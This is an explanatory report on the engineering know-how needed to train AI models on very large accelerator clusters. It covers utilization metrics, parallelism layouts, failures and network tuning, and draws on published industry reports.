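# The engineering know-how needed to train AI models on very large chip clusters

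## How chips become a training run

Training a large AI model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, until its outputs fit a large set of examples. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, and they learn from trillions of tokens, which are words and word fragments. A single chip would take far too long to do this, so companies use thousands or tens of thousands of chips together for weeks to train one model. Making that many chips work together requires different engineering skills from designing the chips or the model.

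### From chip to cluster

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units, named for their original use) are the best known. Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend NPUs are other examples. A server is a computer that holds several accelerators, often four or eight, along with ordinary processors that feed them data. Servers stand in racks, and a network joins the racks into a cluster.

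Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training Beam, a language model, on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 accelerators. Each rack holds 18 servers and 72 accelerators. Links inside the rack give every accelerator 1.8 terabytes per second of bandwidth, counting both directions. Between racks, each accelerator has 400 gigabits per second, less than a tenth as much. Because bandwidth depends on where the accelerators are, engineers have to consider which parts of the work to place near each other.

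### One training step

Training proceeds in steps. At the start of each step, every replica (a full copy of the model, usually spread over many accelerators) has the same parameters. Each replica receives its own share of a batch of text.

In the forward pass, the model processes the text layer by layer and predicts each next token. The software compares these predictions with the real text and computes an error. The backward pass then runs through the layers in reverse and computes the gradients, which measure how the error would change if each parameter moved slightly. Each replica has processed only its own text, so the accelerators next add up their gradients over the network in a joint communication step called a collective. Finally, the optimizer, a rule for turning gradients into adjustments, updates every parameter slightly, and the process repeats with the next batch.

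A normal training step takes about 20 seconds on Meta's clusters, according to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026). A run of several weeks therefore takes many tens of thousands of steps, and each step needs every accelerator.

### Why one chip can hold up all the others

Most large runs use synchronous training, in which every accelerator must finish each step before any can start the next. They have to wait because the next forward pass needs parameters updated with the sum of every accelerator's gradients, and that sum is not complete until the last gradients arrive. A step therefore takes as long as its slowest accelerator. If 16,383 accelerators finish in 10 seconds and one needs 17, the step takes 17 seconds and the other accelerators sit idle for seven.

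Those numbers are plausible. In tests of *Guard* (2026), a system for finding and removing slow machines, the average training step fell from 17 seconds to 10 on a cluster of thousands of GPUs. The comparison comes from months of real pre-training, not a controlled trial, so part of the gain may have had other causes. Slow machines are also hard to spot because they keep working and may produce no error code. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) gives the example of servers on a 504-GPU cluster that engineers repeatedly had to exclude for low speed.

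A broken chip disrupts a run more than a slow one does, because the collective cannot finish without the broken chip's share of the work. Under the usual arrangement, as Salpekar and colleagues explain, all the accelerators must then set up their network connections again and return to the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and optimizer state from which training can resume. The run loses the time this takes and all the progress since the checkpoint.

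### Measuring the waste

Two ratios capture most of what a cluster loses. Model FLOPs utilization, or MFU, covers the time while training is running. A FLOP is a floating-point operation, in practice one addition or multiplication, and every accelerator has a peak speed in FLOPs per second that it could reach if nothing ever held it up. The formula in *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, is the plain one:

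MFU = model FLOPs per second actually achieved ÷ peak FLOPs per second of all the accelerators together

To calculate the numerator of MFU, engineers usually count about six operations per token for each parameter the token passes through, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Some systems save memory by discarding intermediate results and computing them again later. MFU excludes this repeated work because it counts only the model's own calculations, so a cluster can look fully occupied and still have a low MFU.

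Comparing MFU between different models is risky. *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports 55.2% at ByteDance on 12,288 GPUs, while Reflection AI reached 21% in steady running with its Beam model. The gap doesn't reflect engineering skill alone, because the chips and models differ. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model in which each token passes through only 23.4 billion of 501.3 billion parameters, so there is less arithmetic relative to the work of moving data around. Comparing systems on the same model is more informative. In such a comparison, *MegaScale* reports that ByteDance's system had 1.34 times the MFU of Megatron-LM, a widely used open-source training framework, though some of the gain came from changes to the model's design rather than better use of the hardware.

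Effective training time is the share of elapsed time in which the run makes lasting progress. It excludes time spent detecting failures, restarting and repeating lost steps. Reflection AI, which calls this measure goodput, reported 77% over the 21.9 days of Beam's pre-training. Goodput rose from 73.2% to 92.3% for the last stretch, after the company relaunched the run with accumulated fixes, including better alert thresholds and a different checkpoint schedule.

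Some losses can be counted in either of the two ratios, but they should be counted only once. After each restart, Beam's training ran below full speed for a while. Reflection AI counted that loss in MFU, which drops from 21% to 18% when the warm-up periods are included in the average. Another company could count the same minutes as lost time.

### The useful-compute identity

Together the two ratios turn a number of chips into an amount of work:

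useful compute = number of chips × peak speed × MFU × effective training time

A cluster of 16,384 accelerators with 40% MFU and 90% effective training time, both respectable figures, does the work of about 5,900 chips that run at peak speed and never stop (16,384 × 0.40 × 0.90). It loses nearly two thirds of its theoretical capacity.

Reflection AI published enough about Beam to check the formula by calculating the total number of operations in two ways. On the hardware side, 6,144 chips with a peak of 2,250 trillion operations per second each, running for 21.9 days at 18% MFU and 77% effective time, perform about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations. On the model side, six operations for each of 23.4 billion active parameters, over 23.8 trillion tokens, make about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The results are within a tenth of each other, and rounding and small differences in what each count includes can explain the gap.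 A single chip running at peak speed without interruption would have needed about 47 years.

### Know-how as a complement to chips

Money and access to suppliers decide the first two factors. Know-how largely decides the last two, within limits set by the hardware and the model. In economic terms, know-how is a complement to chips, meaning that it makes them more valuable but cannot replace them. A team that raises MFU from 40% to 44% gains the equivalent of about 1,600 extra chips on a cluster of 16,384, or 10,000 on a cluster of 100,000.

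Meta's experience suggests that the value of this skill grows faster than the cluster does. Salpekar and colleagues report 95–97% effective training time for a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. For 100,000 GPUs they calculate 44% under ordinary synchronous recovery, because they expect a failure every 18 minutes and a restart takes 10 minutes. With MFU held constant, three times the chips would do only about 1.4 times the work. Their method keeps the healthy replicas training while a failed one restarts. This raises the figure to 80% without adding chips, so the larger cluster does 2.6 times the work of the smaller one.

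Skill can therefore make up for some missing hardware. Reflection AI's late fixes had about the same effect as adding 1,600 accelerators to a cluster of 6,144. But both ratios are capped at 100%, and in practice they stay well below that. Perfect engineering could multiply the output of the 16,384-chip example by at most 2.8, so a developer with a tenth of a competitor's chips cannot close the gap this way. The quality of the finished model also depends on the training data and the model's design, which require other kinds of expertise.

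### What can be written down

Some of this know-how spreads easily between organisations through code, papers and configuration files. One example comes from Beam's training. Python programs pause now and then to clear unused data from memory, which is called garbage collection. The pauses go unnoticed on one computer, but on thousands they happen at different moments, and each can delay the entire run because every step waits for the slowest participant. Reflection AI switched off the automatic pauses and made all the processes clear their memory together every 50 steps. Anyone who reads this can copy it in minutes, but somebody first had to work out that these small pauses were slowing down a cluster.

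Finding a faulty machine takes a good deal of tacit knowledge, which is skill that people gain through practice and that written instructions do not fully convey. During the job on 32,000 GPUs, Meta's engineers had 37 interruptions in which the numbers in the model had gone wrong. They traced all of them to seven servers, in investigations that took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters, out of two trillion, had suddenly jumped by more than ten million. The engineers identified the server that held those parameters and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools.

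Salpekar and colleagues tell that story in a few lines, and a reader could repeat the final steps. Readers would find it much harder to learn from a written account when to switch from suspecting the code to suspecting a chip, or which of many odd readings is worth a day's work. People mostly learn that from working through similar failures.

Meta's engineers have since turned part of the skill into software, a test that repeats an identical stretch of training and flags any server whose results differ. A newcomer can use the test without having experienced the failures that led to it. Turning more of the skill into software is slow because many of the hard stability problems appear only at large scale, as Jiang and colleagues found at ByteDance. Engineers can't practice for these problems on a small cluster, so they need many chips to learn how to make chips more productive.

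### The scale in late 2026

Some organisations now have hundreds of thousands of chips to practise on. The research group Epoch AI tracks large data centers through satellite images, permits and company disclosures. By its estimate, the largest in computing capacity is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which equals about 1.11 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip used as a common unit. The site has fewer chips than that because newer ones are faster. *Colossus 2* (2026), published by Epoch AI and drawing on a company filing, lists about 110,000 GB200 and 330,000 GB300 processors. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is second, with the equivalent of about 1.02 million H100s. Its chips include 302,400 Nvidia B300s, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026). The computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

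A single training run does not necessarily use a whole site, however. Colossus 2 serves Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as well as its owner, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) notes that operators may divide a facility among many jobs. The training runs that companies have publicly described are smaller than the largest sites. Meta used 100,000 GPUs to pre-train its Llama 4 model, according to a talk at the engineering conference @Scale, and Reflection AI used about 10,500 for the largest stage of Beam's training. The largest documented runs therefore use roughly 100,000 accelerators, while sites several times that size are already in operation.

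The companies at that level built their skill over successive generations of clusters, mostly on Nvidia and Google hardware. Others are trying to reach it with different equipment, mainly Huawei's Ascend chips and their separate software. Governments that restrict chip exports are debating whether they need to protect expertise too, and the answer depends largely on how the skill spreads. It may be a chokepoint, meaning that a rival needs it, cannot quickly replace it, and can be cut off from it by those who have it. Or anyone with enough chips to learn on may be able to acquire it after some expensive months.

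## Dividing a model among thousands of chips

Before a training run starts, engineers decide which parts of the model and data each accelerator will hold. This arrangement, called the layout, has a large effect on MFU. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026) tested many layouts on up to 512 Nvidia B200 GPUs and found that the best could have 3.1 times the MFU of the worst.

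### What has to fit in memory

Engineers first make sure that a layout fits in each chip's memory, because otherwise it will not run. Nvidia gives the example of Llama-405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, in *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a report on its open-source training library. Training the model takes about 810 gigabytes of memory for parameters, 1,620 for gradients, 4,860 for optimizer state (extra data that the optimizer keeps about each parameter) and 5,575 for activations (intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass needs). The total of nearly 12,900 gigabytes would fill 161 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes each.

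Parameters, gradients and optimizer state take 18 bytes per parameter in this example, however much text the model is processing. The memory needed for activations grows with the amount of text, so each replica processes its share of the batch in small portions called micro-batches. Engineers can also save memory by recalculating some activations in the backward pass instead of storing them.

Even so, a large model needs many chips. Engineers have five main ways to divide the work, and large runs combine several of them.

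| Method | What it divides | What the chips exchange | How often | Usual place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | The parameters within each layer | Partial results | In every layer, for every micro-batch | Inside a server or rack |
| Pipeline | The model, by groups of layers | Activations at the boundaries, and their gradients | At every boundary, for every micro-batch | Between servers |
| Data | The batch | Gradients | Once per step | Across the whole cluster |
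| Context | Long sequences | Attention data | In every attention layer | Inside a server or rack if possible |
| Expert | The experts of a mixture-of-experts model | Tokens on their way to and from experts | Twice per expert layer in each pass | Inside a server or rack if possible |

Each division adds communication between chips. In the Megatron Core report, Nvidia therefore advises splitting the model no further than memory requires and using the remaining chips for more replicas.

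### Tensor parallelism

A layer of a language model consists mainly of multiplications by large grids of parameters. In tensor parallelism, each chip in a group holds a slice of every grid. Where a layer multiplies by two grids in succession, engineers split the first by columns and the second by rows, so that each chip can do its share of both multiplications without exchanging data. Each chip then has a partial sum, and the group must add these together before any chip can continue.

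Chips can't easily do other useful work during this exchange, because the addition has to wait for the multiplication and the next operation has to wait for the addition. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the exchange is fast only among chips with direct high-speed links. Cutting the grids too finely also leaves each chip with multiplications too small to keep it busy. Many runs therefore use groups of eight, the number of chips in a common type of server.

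### Pipeline parallelism

In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds a block of consecutive layers, called a stage. Micro-batches pass from one stage to the next, and their gradients travel back in reverse order. Neighbouring stages exchange only the data at their boundary, so the slower links between servers can handle the traffic.

The cost is idle time. At the start of a step, the last stage has nothing to do until the first micro-batch has passed through all the earlier stages. At the end, the stages run out of work one after another. With p equally fast stages and n micro-batches, each stage works for n time slots and waits for p − 1, so:

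idle share = (p − 1) / (p − 1 + n)

For example, Huawei trained its Pangu Ultra model on 8,192 Ascend NPUs. The model is dense, meaning that every token passes through all of its 135 billion parameters. *Pangu Ultra* (2025), by the company's Pangu Team, reports 8-way tensor parallelism inside each eight-chip server, 8 pipeline stages across servers, and 128 replicas (8 × 8 × 128 = 8,192). For most of the training, a batch contained 2,048 sequences, or 16 per replica. With one sequence per micro-batch, chips are idle 7/23 of the time, or about 30%, which is equivalent to leaving about 2,500 of them switched off.

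Huawei cut the idle share to 6.8% by using virtual stages. Each chip holds parts of six smaller blocks from different depths of the model instead of one large block, and every micro-batch passes through the eight groups of chips six times. Each chip still waits for seven slots, but the slots are only a sixth as long. A chip has 6 × 16 = 96 of these shorter slots of work, so it is idle for 7 of every 103 slots.

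Adding virtual stages reduces idle time but can slow training overall, because each boundary adds a transfer. *MoFa* (AIH Training Team, 2025) used a performance model to estimate this trade-off for Llama-405B on 2,048 chips. Going from 8 to 16 virtual stages per chip would save one second of idle time per step but add 2.7 seconds of communication.

The formula also assumes that all stages take equally long, so engineers have to balance the work among them. Besides running its layers, the last stage has to score every token in the vocabulary as a possible next token. If it has as many layers as the other stages, they have to wait for it.

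### Adding chips at a fixed batch size

Adding replicas without enlarging the batch leaves each one with fewer micro-batches to fill its pipeline. If Huawei had doubled its cluster to 16,384 chips, each replica would have had 8 micro-batches, and the idle share would have risen to 7/55, or 13%, even with six virtual stages. The larger cluster would have finished a step only 1.87 times as fast, before counting any additional communication.

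A larger batch would keep the pipeline full, but beyond a certain size the model learns less from each token. ByteDance ran into this limit with MegaScale, its 2024 training system. Jiang and colleagues trained a 175-billion-parameter model using 8-way tensor parallelism, 8 pipeline stages and 6 virtual stages per chip. When they went from 3,072 GPUs to 12,288 but kept the batch at 6,144 sequences, MFU fell from 59.1% to 55.2%.

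If each micro-batch was a single sequence, the pipeline's idle share rose from 0.9% to 3.5%, which explains less than half of that drop. Most of the rest probably came from communication, since each chip had less arithmetic to overlap with it. In a separate test on 256 GPUs, ByteDance switched to an optimizer that tolerates larger batches, tripled the batch size and gained three percentage points of MFU.

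Sarkar and colleagues found that the ratio of micro-batches to pipeline stages explained almost all of the variation in model FLOPs utilization (MFU) between layouts on Amazon's clusters. MFU fell sharply as the ratio approached one and improved little once it was above four.

### Data parallelism and sharding

Data parallelism suits the slowest links in the cluster because replicas exchange gradients only once per step and can do much of this while the backward pass is still running. In its plain form, it saves no memory because every replica keeps a full set of parameters, gradients and optimizer state.

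Sharding the optimizer state solves much of this problem. Each replica keeps the optimizer state for only a slice of the parameters, updates that slice and sends the new values to the other replicas. In Pangu Ultra's layout, each chip holds 1/64 of the model, or about 2.1 billion parameters. At 18 bytes per parameter, these would take up 38 of the chip's 64 gigabytes of memory, including 25 for optimizer state. Dividing the optimizer state among 128 replicas reduces that 25 to 0.2.

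In fully sharded data parallelism, the chips divide the parameters and gradients in the same way. They gather each complete grid over the network just before using it and discard it afterwards. They repeat this for every micro-batch in both the forward and backward passes, which greatly increases network traffic. However, the parameters are available in advance, so the software can fetch them while the chip is busy with earlier work. The timing matters because fetching too early fills up the memory and fetching too late makes the chip wait.

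Existing software often fetches the parameters for a whole block of operations at once. Fan and colleagues at Nvidia schedule the fetch for each multiplication separately. Their method ran a two-trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model at 13 × 10¹⁸ operations per second on 12,288 GB300 GPUs, or about 1,060 trillion per chip. Speed per chip was only 2% lower than on 4,096 GPUs, though in this kind of test the batch grows with the cluster. On a stand-in for the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the method was 1.27 to 1.31 times as fast as a tuned layout with pipeline parallelism. That comparison used at most 1,024 GPUs, but it suggests that large models may not always need a pipeline.

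Fan and colleagues also calculate how much tensor parallelism to combine with sharding. If bandwidth were the only concern, the best size for a tensor group would be:

t* = √(1.2 × (h′ / s) × (B_t / B_c))

Here h′ is the inner width of the layer, s is the number of tokens per chip, B_t is the bandwidth inside the tensor group, and B_c is the bandwidth among the chips that share out the parameters. For a layer as wide as Pangu Ultra's (28,672) and links that are 16 times faster inside the group, the best group has about 12 chips with 4,096 tokens per chip and about 4 with 32,768. The more tokens each chip processes at a time, the better it is to move parameters instead of activations.

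### Context parallelism

The activations of a very long sequence can overflow a chip's memory even after the model has been divided in other ways. Context parallelism addresses this by giving each chip a piece of the sequence. Most operations process each token separately and need no communication between chips, but in attention each token draws on the tokens before it, so the chips have to share data. Nvidia recommends the method for sequences of about 8,000 tokens or more and advises against it below 4,000, where its overhead usually outweighs its benefit.

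Chips given equal pieces of a text do unequal amounts of work, because tokens near the end have many more predecessors to process than those near the beginning. Nvidia's software therefore gives each chip one piece from the front and one from the back. This did not balance the load when Huawei trained Pangu Ultra on sequences of 128,000 tokens, because a sequence could contain several unrelated documents. The team instead gave each chip two pieces of every document.

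### From 43% to 52% on the same chips

With this layout and well-balanced stages, Pangu Ultra reached an MFU of about 43%. Further engineering raised it to over 52%, which is about a fifth more training from the same chips. (*Pangu Ultra* calls this a 9% relative improvement, but the figures show a gain of nine percentage points.)

Much of the work went into kernels, the small programs that each carry out one operation on an accelerator. A kernel normally reads its input from memory and writes its result back, so merging several kernels into one avoids many of these reads and writes. Huawei used merged kernels for attention and several smaller operations. Another merged kernel combined matrix multiplication with the communication that tensor parallelism requires, splitting both into small pieces so that the chips could send one piece while calculating the next. The balanced division of documents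 also helped with long sequences.

Huawei gives no breakdown of the nine points, but ByteDance published one for its own system. In a test on 256 GPUs, Jiang and colleagues raised MFU from 47.7% to 65.3%. Overlapping communication with computation contributed 6.2 points, changes to the model's design 5.6, the larger batch 3.0, faster kernels 1.7, and smaller fixes 1.1.

The two companies used the same tensor, pipeline and virtual-stage settings on chips from different makers. Huawei's training software also built on Nvidia's Megatron framework. Knowledge about layouts therefore seems to carry over fairly easily between kinds of chip, while the kernels need new work for each.

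### Why experts are harder to place

A mixture-of-experts model replaces part of most layers with many small sub-networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 256 experts in each such layer and uses eight per token. Expert parallelism places whole experts on different chips. Tokens travel to the chips that hold their experts, and the results travel back.

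The first difficulty is that such a model needs a lot of memory but does little arithmetic. DeepSeek-V3 has 685 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. It needs many chips just to hold the parameters, and each chip has little computation to overlap with communication. According to Nvidia's Megatron Core report, moving tokens between servers can take up to 60% of training time if engineers do not optimise it.

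Traffic also depends on the text. A popular expert receives more tokens than others, and the other chips in the group wait for the one that holds it. This imbalance caused a worse problem when Reflection AI trained Beam with reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model learns from its own attempts. So many tokens from some texts went to a few experts that chips ran out of memory, even though the texts were within the length limit.

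Attention and experts also need different layouts. Attention uses large grids that divide well among several chips, while experts are already small and become inefficient if engineers cut them further. Nvidia's software now lets engineers give each part its own layout on the same chips. In one example with 256 chips, attention uses 4-way tensor and 2-way context parallelism, 4 pipeline stages and 8 replicas. Older software would have limited each expert group to 8 chips, the number of replicas, but the new arrangement allows groups of 64.

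The best layout depends on the hardware. Nvidia used expert groups of 64 chips for DeepSeek-V3 on two kinds of machine. On H100s, a group spans eight servers, and moving tokens with standard software would take nearly half of each step, so engineers had to speed up this traffic and overlap it with computation. On GB200s, which have fast links among 72 chips, the group fits inside one rack and the delay largely disappears. The main bottleneck there was the CPUs, which could not start kernels quickly enough to keep the GPUs busy.

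### Comparing MFU between dense and expert models

Expert models such as Beam usually have a lower MFU than dense ones such as Pangu Ultra, partly because large matrix multiplications, which accelerators do best, make up less of the work. Nvidia found that these multiplications took about 70% of execution time for Llama-405B and under 50% for DeepSeek-V3. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes an expert model that reached an MFU of about 31% on Nvidia's older A100 GPUs, with each group of experts mostly inside a single four-chip server.

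A model with a low MFU can be the right choice, because MFU does not measure how much the model learns from each calculation. Sarkar and colleagues searched for the expert model that would learn the most on 256 GPUs in 20 days. By their calculations, the best candidate would run at an MFU of only 12.4%. Another would complete 58% more arithmetic in the same time but make larger prediction errors.

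The percentage of peak speed a run achieves also depends on which peak is used. Nvidia's benchmark of DeepSeek-V3 on GB300s reached 1,233 trillion operations per second per chip, using 8-bit numbers for much of the work. That is 55% of a 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion, but about 27% of the 8-bit peak, which is twice as high. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) uses the 16-bit peak even for runs with 8-bit numbers, and labels the result as a reference value. Nvidia's benchmark also forces the router to spread tokens evenly, which avoids the imbalances of real training.

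### How a bad layout shows itself

Engineers diagnose a layout with a profiler, a tool that records what each chip is doing from moment to moment. If the chips must recalculate nearly all activations to avoid running out of memory, the model is divided too little or in the wrong way. Long stretches of communication suggest that a tensor or expert group crosses a slow link. Idle periods at the start and end of every step suggest that the pipeline has too few micro-batches. If the chips are never idle but still slow, the multiplications may be too small.

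These signs can mislead, because a chip that is waiting for another looks as if it is communicating. ByteDance once saw MFU decline gradually over a run. Jiang and colleagues found that calculation time was stable and the network was as fast as before. They concluded that some chips were joining the exchange of gradients late, and traced the delays to irregular pauses in the program code, which a change of layout would not have fixed.

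Slow machines can cause similar confusion. At ByteDance, about 0.5% of machines were substantially slower than the rest, so the same job's speed depended on which machines it ran on, whereas a bad layout is slow on any set of machines.

### What software now decides

Planning software can automate part of this work. It lists possible layouts, discards those that do not fit in memory, estimates the speed of the rest and ranks them. *MLSYSIM* (2026) describes a planner that compares 29 layouts for a model with 175 billion parameters on 2,048 GPUs. In under a second, it picks 8-way tensor parallelism, 2 pipeline stages and 128 replicas. ByteDance used 8 pipeline stages for a model of the same size, though on a different cluster. The planner's memory check covers only parameters and gradients, so it could accept a layout with too few stages to leave room for activations.

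More accurate planners rely on measurements. ScalePlan, built by Sarkar and colleagues, uses timings of the main operations on the actual hardware. Measured network speeds differed from estimates based on specifications by up to a factor of eight. ScalePlan's predictions of MFU were off by 9% to 13% on average, and for the two larger models it correctly identified the five fastest layouts. The AIH Training Team's planner made predictions within 2.4% of measured speed in tests on 64 to 1,024 chips. The team also ranked layouts for 8,192 chips but did not test the planner's accuracy at that size.

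These tools contain much human expertise. *MoFa* lists the rules its planner uses to narrow the search, such as keeping tensor groups inside one server. *Charon* (2026) describes a simulator in which users can enter combinations they already know to be inefficient. A newcomer can benefit from such rules without discovering them, but someone still has to measure new hardware and notice when a rule goes out of date, as happened when racks with 72 linked chips made large expert groups practical.

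*AutoParallel* (2026) chooses a division for each operation separately. For GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, the planner chose data parallelism for attention and tensor parallelism for the rest of the layer. But the largest model in its tests has only 7.1 billion parameters, and its estimates leave out the overlap of communication and computation, which gave ByteDance its largest gain.

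For the largest models, engineers still do much of the tuning by hand. Nvidia describes its layouts for DeepSeek-V3 as the best it found by experiment, since trying every combination is not feasible. Its engineers fit the model into memory, choose a layout, profile it, fix the biggest bottleneck and start again, because each fix can change which layout is best. On the H100s, for example, switching to 8-bit numbers freed memory, which the engineers then used for the buffers needed to overlap the expert traffic.

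## Tuning the network between the chips

A good layout keeps the heaviest traffic on the fastest links, but every large run also has to send some data over slower ones. How long this takes depends on the cables and switches, the software that organises the transfers, and many settings that engineers adjust for each cluster.

### The fast network and the slow one

Accelerators in a large cluster usually belong to two networks. The scale-up network joins the chips inside a server or rack through short, very fast links, such as Nvidia's NVLink. The scale-out network joins servers, racks and buildings, carrying data between network cards through cables and one or more layers of switches.

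Most scale-out networks use either InfiniBand or RoCE, a cheaper alternative based on Ethernet. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements of how long a tiny message takes to travel between two servers. On the same switch, it took 2.8 microseconds with InfiniBand and 3.6 with RoCE. Across several switches, it took 3.7 with InfiniBand and 5.6 with RoCE. However, it is easier to build a very large network with RoCE, because RoCE switches commonly have 128 ports and InfiniBand switches only 64.

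### What a collective costs

A communication library carries out the collectives, and the standard one for Nvidia chips is NCCL. In an all-reduce, the chips add up their data and each receives the total. In a reduce-scatter, each receives only a slice of the total, and in an all-gather, the chips share their slices so that each has the whole. Expert parallelism uses the all-to-all, in which every chip sends different data to every other chip.

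A common way to do an all-reduce is to arrange N chips in a ring. Each chip splits its S bytes of data into N pieces and passes one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers and passes the sum on. After N − 1 steps, each chip holds the finished total for one piece. The finished pieces then travel around the ring in another N − 1 steps. Every step moves S/N bytes over a link with bandwidth B, so:

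time = 2 × (N − 1)/N × S/B

For example, Huawei's Pangu Ultra has 135 billion parameters divided into 64 shards. At two bytes per gradient, each chip has to sum about 4.2 gigabytes of gradients with its counterparts in the other 127 replicas. This takes about a third of a second over a link of 200 gigabits (25 gigabytes) per second. The chips do this only once per step, mostly during the backward pass.

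Tensor parallelism would be impractical over the same link. Between layers, Pangu Ultra represents each token by 12,288 numbers, so a sequence of 4,096 tokens takes up about 100 megabytes. A tensor group has to add up an array of this size four times per layer, twice in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. With eight chips in the group, each of these all-reduces would take 7 milliseconds. Each chip holds about 12 layers and processes 16 sequences per step, so the 768 all-reduces in a step would take 5.4 seconds. The chips would be idle for most of that time. At the speed of the links inside a GB300 rack, 900 gigabytes per second in each direction, the total would be 0.15 seconds.

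*MCCL* (Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues, 2026) reports the same contrast in a simulated training run of Llama-405B. Tensor-parallel all-gathers are a tenth as large as data-parallel ones but about 33,000 times as frequent. Tensor-parallel collectives take about a third of the training time, while data-parallel ones take less than 1%.

### A network across several buildings

A cluster of 100,000 GPUs may not fit in one building. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes the RoCE network that Meta built for this scale. Each building has three layers of switches. The first connects the GPUs in a rack, the second connects racks into a zone, and the third connects zones. The third-layer switches in different buildings are linked directly.

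The links between zones and between buildings cannot carry all the data that the GPUs could send. Their oversubscription ratio is 1:2.8, so if all GPUs sent data out of their zone at once, each would get about 36% of its full speed. The ratio was 1:7 in the network for Llama 3, Meta's previous generation of models. Distance also adds delay because data passes through more switches and longer cables. Compared with latency within a rack, latency is 7 times as high between racks in the same zone, 15 times as high between zones and 30 times as high between buildings.

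These limits largely determine which traffic can cross between buildings. At 36% of full speed, the gradient exchange in the Pangu Ultra example would take about a second, which is short compared with a 20-second step. The tensor-parallel exchanges would take 15 seconds, not counting the extra latency.

Meta keeps tensor-parallel groups on the fastest links. Pipeline traffic often crosses between racks and sometimes between zones. Meta used to run fully sharded data parallelism across all the GPUs, so parameters had to travel over the whole network. Now each group of about 4,000 GPUs holds a full replica of the model, and only gradients travel the longest distances, between groups. The job scheduler assigns work that needs heavy communication to GPUs that are close together, and users can specify how many GPUs a job should get in each rack, zone and building.

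High latency also affects the choice of algorithm. The formula for the ring leaves out the fixed delay in each step, which adds up when there are many steps. An all-gather among 1,024 chips takes 1,023 steps in a ring but only 10 with recursive doubling, in which chips pair up, swap everything they have, and repeat this with new partners. Meta's engineers borrowed this method from older supercomputers. They tried several orders of partners and found that starting with the farthest worked best, probably because the chips have the least data to send in the first exchange. They kept the ring for adding up gradients between buildings, though. Each GPU in a ring sends to only one neighbour, so fewer streams of data compete for the narrow links.

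### Routing and load balance

There are usually several paths between two servers, and Ethernet switches normally choose one for each stream of data by a fixed calculation on the stream's addresses. This works well for thousands of small, unrelated connections, but training produces a few large streams in a regular pattern, and several of them can end up on the same link. When that happens, the collective operation runs far below the speed of the links, even though nothing is broken and other links have spare capacity.

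Zhao and colleagues found that this kind of routing severely slowed collectives on RoCE. Engineers can avoid collisions by setting the paths by hand, but they have to redo this when the traffic changes. Zhao and colleagues recommend adaptive routing, which spreads packets over several paths according to current conditions.

DeepSeek also reduced the problem by dividing its network into eight separate networks. Each of the eight GPUs in a server connects to a different one, so congestion in one does not spread to the others. Each network needs only two layers of switches. DeepSeek estimates that this design costs $4,390 per connection, against $7,500 for a conventional three-layer network. On 2,048 GPUs, training was as fast as with a single shared network.

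A similar imbalance can arise inside a network card. *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes VCCL, a library that the Chinese company Infrawaves uses on clusters of up to 24,000 GPUs. Some of these clusters have network cards with two ports, and a setting called bonding makes the two ports appear to the software as one. In a test between two servers, the transfer speed fell from 380 to 220 gigabits per second with bonding switched on. The engineers studied the card driver's internals and found a way to divide the connections evenly between the ports.

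### Competition for the chip's cores

An Nvidia GPU does its arithmetic on many cores, and NCCL, the standard communication software, uses some of them to move data. NCCL normally copies data into its own buffer before sending it, and the receiving GPU copies it out again. The cores doing this are not available for the model's calculations. A sign of this problem is that calculations slow down whenever they overlap with communication, even though the network is working normally.

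Meta's library, NCCLX, avoids the copies where it can. A program on the CPU gives the network card the data's address, and the card sends the data directly to its final place in the other GPU's memory. For the medium-sized messages typical of pipeline parallelism, this was 1.09 to 2.7 times as fast as copying. NCCLX as a whole shortened the training steps of Llama 4 models by up to 12% compared with NCCL. It also cut the communication software's memory use on each GPU from about 8 gigabytes to just over 4. The library also connects GPUs faster after a restart and helps locate hung ones.

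According to Zhang and colleagues, Meta's method still runs a tiny kernel on the GPU to keep communication and calculation in the right order. For transfers between pairs of GPUs, VCCL does this with instructions that need no core. In an earlier version of VCCL, the CPU kept the order, and training occasionally hung. The engineers eventually found that the CPU handled signals one at a time, so two GPUs could each be waiting for a signal that the other could not send.

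In tests on models with 177 and 314 billion parameters, VCCL increased training throughput by 4.00% on average and 5.28% at most compared with NCCL. An imitation of Meta's method, which occupied a single core, was up to 1.73% slower than VCCL. But the advantage shrinks as the cluster grows, because the GPUs spend more time on the gradient exchange, which VCCL does not speed up:

gain = (T_n − T_v) / (T_v + α)

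T_n and T_v are the computing times per step with NCCL and VCCL, and α is the gradient exchange time. If VCCL reduces computing time from 10.5 seconds to 10, the gain is 5% when α is zero and 4% when α is 2.5 seconds. Zhang and colleagues also saw little or no gain when the batch was too small to keep the GPUs busy, because NCCL could use idle cores.

### Message sizes and congestion

Removing the copies caused a new problem at Meta. The old method split messages into pieces of 128 to 512 kilobytes and sent each piece only when the receiver had room for it. Without this limit, GPUs sent whole messages into the network at once. Data piled up in the switches, and performance was disappointing.

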